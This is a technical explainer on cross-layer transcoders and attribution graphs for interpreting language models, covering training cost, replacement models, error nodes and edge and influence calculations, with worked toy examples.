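As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, the first CLT would have about 63 billion parameters and the second about 380 billion, each more than twenty times the size of the model it is meant to explain. The second run used eighteen times as much compute as the first, and much of the difference comes from its larger number of features and tokens.

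Memory, as well as computing time, makes CLTs difficult to train. Researchers can train per-layer transcoders one at a time, but they have to hold an entire CLT in memory at once. Ameisen and colleagues split the features across many chips. Each chip computes its features' contribution to every reconstruction, and the chips then exchange and sum these contributions. Each chip does as much arithmetic as it would for per-layer transcoders, but the CLT multiplies the network bandwidth needed by the number of layers in the model.

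The training data also take up a lot of storage because training a CLT requires the inputs and outputs of every MLP. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published a joint replication of the method. They estimated that storing these data for a billion tokens from a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take more than 130 terabytes. Most groups therefore use a smaller buffer that they keep refilling, which limits how thoroughly they can shuffle the tokens. It isn't clear how much shuffling matters. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without it gave significantly worse results, while Lindsey and colleagues found that it made training less stable but hardly affected the final quality.

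### The first results

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and on 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. One of 18L's layers has no MLP, so its CLT has 17. The largest CLTs gave these results, where an error of 0% would be a perfect reconstruction:

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
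| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0, all layers together | 88 | 235 |

An L0 of 88 means that about five of the nearly 600,000 features in each layer are active on an average token. The Haiku CLT has three times as many features and uses more of them per token, yet its error is almost twice as large. This suggests that larger models are harder to replace, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

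Adding features helped on both models. In 18L, the error fell while L0 stayed roughly the same. In Haiku, both fell, but the researchers also raised the sparsity penalty as the CLT grew. Without that increase, L0 rose with the CLT's size.

The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model assess the features in two automated tests. Scores on both tests rose with CLT size, but larger CLTs also trained for longer, so the improvement reflects both changes. CLTs scored higher than per-layer transcoders, and both kinds of transcoder scored far higher than the underlying model's neurons, even when the researchers ignored weak neuron activations, which are the hardest to interpret.

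CLT features also differ in how widely they write across layers. Some contribute mainly to one or a few layers, others have strong outputs all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Comparing a CLT with per-layer transcoders at equal numbers of features favours the CLT, because with 17 layers it has five times as many parameters. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared the two using the same amount of training compute, and report that CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. They explain that a CLT needs far fewer features in total to reach a given quality, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires. They add that other groups could still get interesting results from per-layer transcoders if they find them easier to train or have less compute.

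Lindsey and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. They gave the per-layer transcoders 131,072 features per layer and the CLT 32,768, which made their parameter counts roughly equal. They then built attribution graphs for 260 prompts and calculated the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through features alone, not reconstruction errors. CLTs generally scored higher at a given L0, and they also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the per-layer transcoders as "not dramatically worse", which is probably the fairest summary of the evidence. CLTs seem to be the better choice for someone with the resources to use them, but per-layer transcoders are still useful.

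The same experiments included skip transcoders, which Paulo and colleagues had expected to be good for finding circuits. In theory, their linear paths should act as extra decoders in later layers, capturing some of a CLT's benefit with less compute. On GPT-2 small, skip transcoders reconstructed the MLPs more accurately than plain transcoders but mostly had lower replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the linear paths also pass on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip paths helped on balance, though less than a CLT did. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that skip paths improved both per-layer transcoders and CLTs, but their only evidence on circuits is the graph for a single prompt.

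This leaves it unclear why CLTs work. One hypothesis is that an MLP partly acts as a linear map that carries old information forward, and that the cross-layer decoders capture this. If this fully explained why CLTs work, skip transcoders should do about as well. Lindsey and colleagues list what cross-layer connections correspond to in the model as an open question.

### Attempts to make training cheaper

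Ameisen and colleagues suspected that features could share most of their decoder weights, perhaps by replacing the separate decoder vectors with a single linear map from each layer to the next, common to all features. Lindsey and colleagues tried two other ways of sharing weights. In an incremental CLT, all features that write to a layer use that layer's own decoder, so the number of decoder blocks grows only linearly with depth. It did about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, and with a skip path added, it matched a CLT. The other variant gave each feature one decoder vector for all layers, with a learned scale and offset for each layer, but did no better than the incremental CLT.

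Sparse decoding has been more successful. A standard implementation multiplies every decoder vector by its feature's activation, although nearly all the activations are zero. Sparse decoding looks up and adds only the vectors of active features, so the amount of computation depends on L0 and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues hadn't implemented this, but calculated that it could cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues used a version of it for Gemma Scope 2, where computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, though the number of parameters still grows with the square.

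McDougall and colleagues also avoided starting from random weights by assembling each CLT from per-layer transcoders they had already trained. At first they combined features from different layers directly, but this produced many copies of the same concept, which CLTs are meant to prevent. They then went through the layers from the earliest onward and, for every feature they selected, excluded the most similar features in later layers. They began training with a high L0 target and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

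*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that combines several of these techniques. The library spreads features over several chips and switches to sparse decoding during training once few enough features are active. It can also store the model's activations as compressed 8-bit integers, which reduces disk space by a factor of up to 3.6 but adds a 12.5% error to the stored values. The authors used the library to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100s (136 chip hours), which is within reach of a university group. They report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8.

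Training a CLT directly for the graphs researchers want hasn't worked so far. Draye and colleagues tried to optimize the replacement score and got unstable, noisy results. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 so that the model with all its MLPs replaced would predict more like the original. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

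### Dividing the active features among layers

Unlike a single-layer transcoder, a CLT requires a choice of how many features to activate in each layer. With JumpReLU and a sparsity penalty summed over all layers, training determines these numbers, but the total is hard to control. The usual TopK function controls the total by fixing the number in every layer, even though some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others.

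Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, fix only the total. For each token, they give feature $i$ of layer $\ell$ a score

$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(z_i^{\ell}, 0) \cdot \lVert \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$$

where $z_i^{\ell}$ is the encoder's output before the activation function and the norm is again that of the joined decoder vector. They pool the features of all $L$ layers, keep the $L \cdot k$ with the highest scores, and set the rest to zero. Suppose there are three layers with a budget of three features, and the two highest scores are 1.0 and 0.2 in the first layer, 4.0 and 3.5 in the second, and 0.6 and 0.1 in the third. Ordinary TopK keeps one feature per layer, with scores of 1.0, 4.0 and 0.6. Cross-Layer TopK keeps 4.0, 3.5 and 1.0, so the second layer gets two features and the third gets none.

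Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 32,768 features per layer on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and compared their rule with three others. JumpReLU used a penalty that pushes L0 toward a chosen value. BatchTopK pools features across all layers and all tokens in a training batch, and needs a fixed threshold for each feature after training. Unexplained variance is the reconstruction error as a share of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. Dead features are those that had stopped firing by the end of training. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from reconstruction errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

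| Method | L0 | Unexplained variance | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Per-Layer TopK is the cleanest comparison for Cross-Layer TopK because the two runs differ only in how they select features. On the same 100 prompts, Cross-Layer TopK did modestly better, lowering the average unexplained variance by about half a percentage point and raising the replacement score by 0.04. It gave most of the layers from 10 to 22 between 12 and 14 features each, and the last layer fewer than one on average, whereas Per-Layer TopK gave every layer 10. Unexplained variance fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points in layers 15 to 19, where Per-Layer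 TopK had left more than 40% unexplained, but it rose in all of the last nine layers, by as much as 2.2 points.

Some early layers also got more features than their low error would suggest, with 13.8 in layer 3. The scoring rule helps explain this, because an early feature can write to more layers, which increases its joined norm and therefore its score.

The result for JumpReLU is weaker evidence. Over 40% of its features were dead, which suggests the run went badly, and Zhuo and colleagues say the method is sensitive to the weight of the penalty. They also used a penalty other than tanh. Lindsey and colleagues, who did use tanh, found that JumpReLU gave the best CLTs on GPT-2 small, though it needed more tuning than TopK. The practical case for Cross-Layer TopK is therefore mainly that it is easier to use. Its L0 is known in advance, and its fixed number of active features suits sparse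 decoding, which made each training step 2.9 times faster on 128 chips.

Because L0 stays fixed, Zhuo and colleagues could also measure the effect of dictionary size alone. Doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If the trend for dictionary size continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. This is a long extrapolation, since they tested only a fourfold range of sizes, but it suggests that larger dictionaries alone won't remove the reconstruction error soon.

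### Which open models have one

The resources that CLTs require have limited what researchers have released. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list the transcoders that work with *circuit-tracer*, their widely used open library for computing attribution graphs. The table combines their list with the other releases.

| Model | Cross-layer transcoders | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features | Yes |
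| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Yes, in Gemma Scope 2 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | None in Gemma Scope 2 | Yes |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes for 8B-Base, from Zhuo and colleagues; others from Hansen | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Yes | None listed |

Gemma Scope 2 is the clearest example of this pattern. McDougall and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, but trained CLTs only for the two smallest. The CLTs come in two widths, with L0 targets of 50 and 150, with and without skip paths, and with matching versions for the chat models. For the three larger models, the only multi-layer dictionaries are crosscoders that cover four selected layers. These reconstruct the residual stream at those layers and don't replace the MLPs.

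GPT-OSS 20B is the largest model in the table with a CLT. Researchers tracing circuits in Gemma 3 27B have to use per-layer transcoders or pay for a very large CLT training run. Zhuo and colleagues say that the cost of each run also kept them from training larger CLTs.

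## Building the replacement model, for all inputs and for one prompt

A trained CLT predicts what each MLP will write to the residual stream. Researchers build a replacement model by substituting these predictions for the MLPs' real outputs. The full replacement model runs on any prompt but often gives a different answer from the original model. The local replacement model is built for a single prompt and adds back the difference between the predicted and real outputs, so it always gives the original model's answer on that prompt.

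### Running the model without its MLPs

In each layer of the full replacement model, attention runs as it does in the original. The layer's CLT features then read the residual stream, and the model adds the CLT's reconstruction to the stream in place of the MLP's output.

If this model behaved like the original on every input, researchers could explain the work of the MLPs entirely in terms of features, but its errors compound. During training, every encoder reads the original model's residual stream, so errors in reconstructing earlier layers don't affect its input. In the full replacement model, an error in the first layer enters the stream, and every later layer reads a stream unlike any in the training data and adds errors of its own. Attention heads may attend to different positions. Features near their thresholds may switch on or off, and in a CLT each of these mistakes can affect every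 later layer.

The two-layer Copenhagen example from the previous section shows how a small error can grow. There, feature A had an activation of 2 and wrote exactly what the first MLP writes, (2, 0). Feature B, in layer 2, read (4, 1) and had an activation of 1, above its threshold of 0.5. Suppose A's decoder vector for layer 1 is (1, 0.3) instead of the correct (1, 0), so that A writes (2, 0.6) to that layer. The squared error is 0.36, or 9% of the squared length of the correct output, which is less than the average error of about 11.5% for the largest 18L CLT.

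The second layer now reads (4, 1.6). B's encoder gives 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so B is inactive. The reconstruction of the second MLP's output, which should be (1.5, 3), changes from (1, 3) to (1, 2), and its squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.25. The training loss doesn't include this increase, because B reads (4, 1) in training and is active.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes between reconstruction, which is how well the transcoders approximate each MLP's output, and replacement, which is how well the whole replaced model predicts like the original. Despite its name, the replacement score described earlier measures reconstruction, because researchers calculate it with the errors added back. One can improve while the other gets worse. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2, the replaced model's predictions became more like the original's,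 but its replacement score fell.

### The 50% result

Ameisen and colleagues tested full replacement by checking how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With their largest CLT for 18L, the two agreed on about 50% of prompts. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders with as many features in total. One likely reason is that a CLT feature can write directly to late layers, so its signal passes through fewer reconstructions.

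The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, with the books removed. One came from a patent and ended "the optical fiber 104 is optically", where the next word is "coupled". Ameisen and colleagues sampled the passages at random but kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" tokens such as those that are easy to predict from the preceding words.

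This selection makes the test much harder because it removes the tokens on which even a poor replacement would agree with the original. If the original gives its top token a probability of 99%, no other token can have more than 1%, so the top logit leads by at least ln 99, or about 4.6. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 40% and 30%, the lead is only ln(4/3), or about 0.29. An error that shifts the difference between the two logits by 0.5 can change the answer in the second case but not in the first. Keeping only correct predictions probably makes the test slightly easier, since it removes some cases where the model was guessing.

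Ameisen and colleagues call this measure a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can ruin the result, and getting most of the steps right earns no credit.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as remarkable, while Barez and colleagues write that the predictions match on "only about 50%" of prompts. It is impressive that a model with every MLP replaced gets so many difficult tokens right, given the errors in all 17 reconstructions. But 50% is too low for explaining a particular answer, because the replacement model would often give a different answer from the one researchers want to explain. The result also comes from a small research model. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has almost twice the reconstruction error, so its full replacement would probably do worse on a similar test.

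### Higher agreement in open models

Some reported figures for open models are far higher. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3 models handle the memory of an AI agent that stores facts about its user between conversations. They traced three tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact when a new one arrives, and answering a question from stored facts. They used per-layer transcoders and compared each replacement model with the original on 50 prompts per task. The last column shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical.

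| Model | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

With 150 prompts per model, these percentages correspond to two or four disagreements.

All of Mao and colleagues' prompts for a given task use the same template, which ends partway through a line of structured output so that the next token begins the answer. In the decision task, the model has only four options: add, update, delete or none. Mao and colleagues don't describe a filter that removes tokens the model predicts with near certainty. Agreement on such prompts is weak evidence of agreement on ordinary text. The comparison with the CLT for 18L also involves different models and a different kind of transcoder, so the results don't show that the Qwen3 transcoders are twice as good.

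It is also unclear whether Mao and colleagues tested full replacement. They don't say whether they left out the reconstruction errors, and the replacement model they define for tracing circuits adds them back. With the errors included, the replacement should match the original model except for rounding, and the figures look rather like that. The largest divergence is 0.0026, whereas Lindsey and colleagues' fine-tuned replacement for GPT-2 had a divergence of 0.20, though on different text. The 0.6B and 14B models also used sparser transcoders, which would normally reconstruct the MLPs less accurately, yet their replacements matched the originals as well as the others did or slightly better.

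One of Mao and colleagues' main findings is that they detected no circuit for extracting facts in the 0.6B model. They cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the explanation. If their test included the errors, even very poor transcoders would pass, so the agreement can't rule them out.

*DifFRACT* describes a clearer test on the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. The researchers replaced all 32 MLPs for which they had trained transcoders, left attention and normalisation unchanged, and added no error terms. On 512 prompts, the replaced model produced qualitatively the same images as the original, though not identical ones. This is encouraging, but it is a looser standard than matching a language model's top token, because an image can change slightly and still look the same.

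A more informative test for open language models would measure full replacement on general text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* does this with FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and reports both top-token accuracy and KL divergence.

### The local replacement model

To study a particular answer, researchers need a model that gives that answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

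1. They run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and token position, they record the input and output of the MLP, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators.
2. They give the recorded MLP inputs to the CLT, which produces the feature activations and a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ of each MLP output.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.
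4. They subtract each reconstruction from the MLP's real output $\mathbf{y}$ and add the difference back as a constant. For layer $\ell$ and position $t$, this error is

$$\mathbf{e}^{(\ell,t)} = \mathbf{y}^{(\ell,t)} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(\ell,t)}$$

The same construction works with per-layer transcoders, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses it for the Qwen3 models.

Adding the error terms is enough to make the replacement model's outputs match the original model's, even without freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Once the first MLP's output is correct, the next layer receives the correct residual stream, so it computes these correctly too, and the same holds for each later layer.

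To make the model easier to analyse, researchers freeze attention and normalisation so that both become linear, but this leaves out why the heads attended where they did. The only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's activation function. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a very large fully connected neural network that spans all the tokens of the prompt.

The table applies this to the Copenhagen example, using A's slightly wrong decoder vector. The example has no attention or normalisation, so the only change is adding the errors.

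| | Original | Full replacement | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 reads | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Layer 1 writes | (2, 0) | (2, 0.6) | (2, 0.6) + (0, −0.6) = (2, 0) |
| Layer 2 reads | (4, 1) | (4, 1.6) | (4, 1) |
| B's activation | – | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 writes | (1.5, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) + (0.5, 0) = (1.5, 3) |
| Final stream | (5.5, 4) | (5, 3.6) | (5.5, 4) |

The local replacement model ends with exactly the same residual stream as the original model. The logits depend only on this final stream, so they are also the same.

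### Why an exact match is not evidence

The local replacement model matches the original for any reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$, because $\hat{\mathbf{y}} + (\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}) = \mathbf{y}$. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the local model as passing information to the CLT but preserving the original MLP outputs.

A useless CLT would match equally well. If neither A nor B were active in the example, the reconstructions would both be (0, 0) and the errors would be (2, 0) and (1.5, 3). The final stream would still be (5.5, 4), but the features would explain nothing. Neither the match nor the training loss can show whether the second MLP in the original responds to what the first one wrote.

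Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. For example, the line $6x - 9$ touches the curve $x^2$ at $x = 3$, where both equal 9, but at $x = 5$ the line gives 21 and the curve 25. To find out whether the local model works the same way as the original, researchers have to change something in both and compare the effects.

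The exact match also requires a lot of information from the original model. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 20 tokens has 720 error vectors, or almost 3 million numbers. Researchers have to recalculate them if even one word of the prompt changes.

### Error nodes and the computation they hide

In the graph of the local replacement model, each error vector becomes an error node. It can contribute to later features and to the output, but it has no inputs because it is a constant. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". In the original model, the MLP computed this part of its output from the stream, as it did the rest. The local model leaves out that computation, so a path traced backward stops at any error node it reaches.

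Feature B shows what this looks like. Its input of 1 has three sources:

- The stream that layer 1 reads, (2, 1), contributes 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.
- Feature A's output, (2, 0.6), contributes 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.4.
- The error node, (0, −0.6), contributes 0.6.

The error node is the largest contributor, and without it B would be below its threshold, so most of the explanation for why B is active is missing. Here, the error node only corrects a mistake in A's decoder vector. In other cases, it may stand for a concept that the CLT has no feature for, which Ameisen and colleagues say happens partly because their dictionaries are too small to cover everything the model might know. Error nodes are not interpretable, so we can't tell from the node itself which of these has happened.

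Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part of the computation "dark matter". Unlike Ge and colleagues, who removed reconstruction errors from their graphs, they keep these errors, so a reader can at least see how much is missing and where.

Small errors at each step can add up to a large loss over a whole path. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, so in both graphs about a fifth of the input to an important node came from errors. But the replacement scores, which count only influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features, were 0.61 and 0.37. A rough calculation suggests that these scores differ so much because the paths differ in length. The average path reported earlier had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If features account for 80% of the input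 at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% of the influence remains, and if they account for 78% at each of 3.7 steps, about 40% remains.

In some cases, errors hide almost all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malicious software, disguised with scrambled letters and irregular capitals, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

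Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised by this, since the prompt was very unlike typical text and a CLT is likely to reconstruct the model poorly on such inputs. It is still a serious limitation for safety research, because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text, and an explanation would be especially useful in those cases.

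## Attribution graphs: computing the path from prompt to answer

An attribution graph maps the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the candidate next tokens. Its edges are the direct effects of these nodes on one another. Researchers freeze attention and normalisation so that they can calculate these effects exactly.

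The small, invented graph below shows why a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It has two features: "Texas", which is active at the token "Dallas", and "say Austin", which is active at the last token and promotes "Austin" as the next token. A later section covers real graphs of this question, which have far more nodes.

| Target | Source | Edge weight | Share of the target's inputs |
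|---|---|---|---|
| "Austin" logit | "say Austin" | 6 | 0.75 |
| "Austin" logit | "Texas" | 2 | 0.25 |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 |
| "say Austin" | token "capital" | 3 | 0.375 |
| "say Austin" | error | −1 | 0.125 |
| "Texas" | token "Dallas" | 3 | 0.75 |
| "Texas" | error | 1 | 0.25 |

The shares are based on the absolute values of the weights. For example, the weights into "say Austin" have a total size of 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so "Texas" has a share of 4/8.

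### The four types of node

Each node has an input vector, an output vector or both. The input vector determines what the node picks up from the residual stream, and the output vector is what the node adds to the stream.

| Node | What it stands for | Input vector | Output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | One token of the prompt | None | The token's embedding |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Its encoder vector | Its decoder vectors, scaled by its activation |
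| Error | What the features missed in one MLP's output at one position | None | The error vector |
| Output | One candidate for the next token | The token's unembedding vector minus the average one | None |

A feature that is active at three tokens has three nodes in the graph. Edges start at token, feature and error nodes, and they end at feature and output nodes. The graph has one error node for each layer and token position (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026), so the graph for a 20-token prompt in a model with 17 MLPs has 340 error nodes.

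For output nodes, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* subtracts the average unembedding vector because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A feature that raises every logit by 5 therefore gets an edge of zero. By default, *circuit-tracer* creates output nodes for the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, with a limit of ten nodes. Researchers can also trace the difference between two logits. In the Dallas example, tracing "Austin" minus "Houston" would cancel the effect of a feature that promotes all Texan cities equally.

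Inactive features have no nodes, which keeps the graph small but can hide part of the explanation. If the token "capital" had suppressed a "say Houston" feature that would otherwise have determined the answer, the graph would not show that suppression. Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph, but they first have to guess which of the millions of inactive features matters.

### The weight of an edge

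Let $s$ be a source feature in layer $\ell_s$ and $t$ a target feature in a later layer $\ell_t$. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the weight of the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell}^{\blacktriangledown}\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector it writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The sum covers every layer a cross-layer feature writes to before the target reads the stream. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses per-layer transcoders, whose features each write only to their own layer, so its formula has only one term.

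$J_{\ell}^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It describes how a small change in the residual stream where the source writes would change the stream where the target reads. The triangle means that the calculation treats attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs as constants.

Holding the MLP outputs constant restricts each edge to a direct effect. In the invented graph, "Texas" affects the logit partly through "say Austin". If the derivative also went through the MLPs, the edge from "Texas" to the logit would contain some of this indirect effect, and the graph would include it twice.

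For an edge from a token or error node, the weight is the same product, except that the node's output vector replaces the scaled decoder vectors. For an edge to an output node, the adjusted unembedding vector replaces $e_t$.

"Texas" has an activation of 4. Its $w$ is 1 for "say Austin" and 0.5 for the logit, which gives the two edge weights in the table, 4 and 2. On another prompt, the activation could be different, and so could $w$, which depends on the attention patterns.

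### The Jacobian as a sum of paths

With the MLPs held constant, a vector can move through a layer in only two ways. It can stay at its token position in the residual stream, or an attention head can copy it to the same or a later position. Each route from source to target is therefore a series of such steps, and the Jacobian is the sum over all routes:

$$J_{\ell}^{\blacktriangledown} = \sum_{p} \pi_p, \qquad \pi_p = \prod_i \pi_i$$

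A residual step $\pi_i$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged. A step through a head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the attention that the later position pays to the earlier one. (The matrices are transposed when one works backward from the target, and the frozen normalisation adds constant factors that the formula leaves out.)

Suppose the "Texas" feature is active in layer 1 at the token "Dallas", and the "say Austin" feature is active in layer 3 at the last token. Because the two features are at different tokens, every path between them must include an attention head. The match between a source feature and a target feature is the inner product of the source's decoder vector, as copied by the head, with the target's encoder vector.

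| What "Texas" writes | Route to the last token | Attention | Match | Contribution to $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 vector | Head in layer 2, then residual stream | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1 vector | Residual stream, then head in layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2 vector | Head in layer 3 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to $w = 1$. The edge combines all three routes, so a reader can't tell from its weight which heads carried the information.

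Real models have too many paths to list. With eight heads per layer, a vector has nine ways through each layer even if it stays at the same token position, so two features ten layers apart have $9^{10}$ paths between them, about 3.5 billion. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating derivatives in a neural network, sums the contributions of all these paths without listing them.

### Why a feature's incoming edges add up

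Because the residual stream is a sum, its inner product with a feature's encoder vector splits into one term for each token, earlier feature and error node. The feature's pre-activation, which is its value before the activation function, is therefore

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The edges into "say Austin" sum to 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, which is above the feature's threshold, so its activation is also 6. The edges into "Texas" sum to 3 + 1 = 4. If the encoder has a bias, it adds a constant that no edge represents.

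Without the error nodes, the edges into "say Austin" would add up to 7 instead of its activation in the original model.

### One backward pass per target

Researchers calculate all the edges into a target at once:

1. They place the target's input vector, as a gradient, at the point where the target reads the residual stream.
2. They run a backward pass through the original model, treating attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs as constants.
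3. Wherever an earlier node writes to the stream, they take the inner product of the gradient there with the node's output vector. For a cross-layer feature, they add up the results from all the layers to which it writes.

Computing the invented graph takes three backward passes: one for the logit, one for "say Austin" and one for "Texas". In general, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of active features.

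*circuit-tracer* contrasts running a backward pass for each target with earlier methods. One earlier method sets each active feature to zero in turn and reruns the model. This also takes one pass per feature, but it measures only the feature's total effect on the output. Gradient-based approximations of that effect are faster but less accurate. The backward passes give the exact weight of every edge, but only with the attention patterns and normalisation frozen.

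The number of edges grows much faster than the number of features. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 feature nodes and 11 million pairs of nodes. An edge's source must be in an earlier layer than its target and can't be at a later token, which rules out many pairs but still leaves millions.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes build the graph in order of importance. They start with the output nodes, estimate which features influence them most, and calculate the edges into those features first. They then update the estimates and repeat until they have processed a chosen number of nodes. Until they process a feature, they count it as an error, because they don't yet know what activated it.

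In the invented graph, the first pass gives "say Austin" 75% of the influence on the logit and "Texas" 25%. The second pass, for "say Austin", shows that "Texas" also acts through that feature, which raises the total influence of "Texas" to 62.5%. Stopping here would trace the answer back to "Texas" but not to "Dallas".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* processes at most 7,500 features per graph, the default in *circuit-tracer*. Building a graph took a few seconds for Qwen3-0.6B and a minute or two for Qwen3-14B.

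### Influence along every path

Influence measures a node's importance along all the paths that lead from it to the output. Edge weights alone don't show this, because each weight covers only a direct connection. For example, the token "Dallas" has no direct edge to the logit, but the answer depends on it.

To calculate it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for its target, so that each target's inputs sum to 1. These shares form a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. $A$ contains the paths with one edge, $A^2$ those with two, and so on, which gives the influence matrix

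$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A feature can affect only later layers, so no path can return to its starting point, and the series ends after a finite number of terms. The row of $B$ for the "Austin" logit contains the influence of every node on that answer. If a graph has several output nodes, researchers average their rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

The longest path in the invented graph has three edges:

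| Node | Paths with one edge | Two edges | Three edges | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.75 | – | – | 0.75 |
| "Texas" | 0.25 | 0.375 | – | 0.625 |
| Token "Dallas" | – | 0.1875 | 0.28125 | 0.46875 |
| Token "capital" | – | 0.28125 | – | 0.28125 |
| Error into "Texas" | – | 0.0625 | 0.09375 | 0.15625 |
| Error into "say Austin" | – | 0.09375 | – | 0.09375 |

"Dallas" has one path through "Texas" alone, with strength 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and another through "Texas" and "say Austin", with strength 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.28125. The two tokens have a combined influence of 0.75, and the two errors have a combined influence of 0.25. These add up to 1 because every path ends at a token or an error when followed backward.

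Because influence uses absolute values, it measures how much a node matters but not whether it helps or hinders the answer. The error's edge into "say Austin" lowers that feature's activation, yet it counts as much as a positive edge of the same size. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. In the example, this would remove the error from the calculation and raise the tokens' influence from 0.75 to 0.83, even though the transcoder would be no more accurate.

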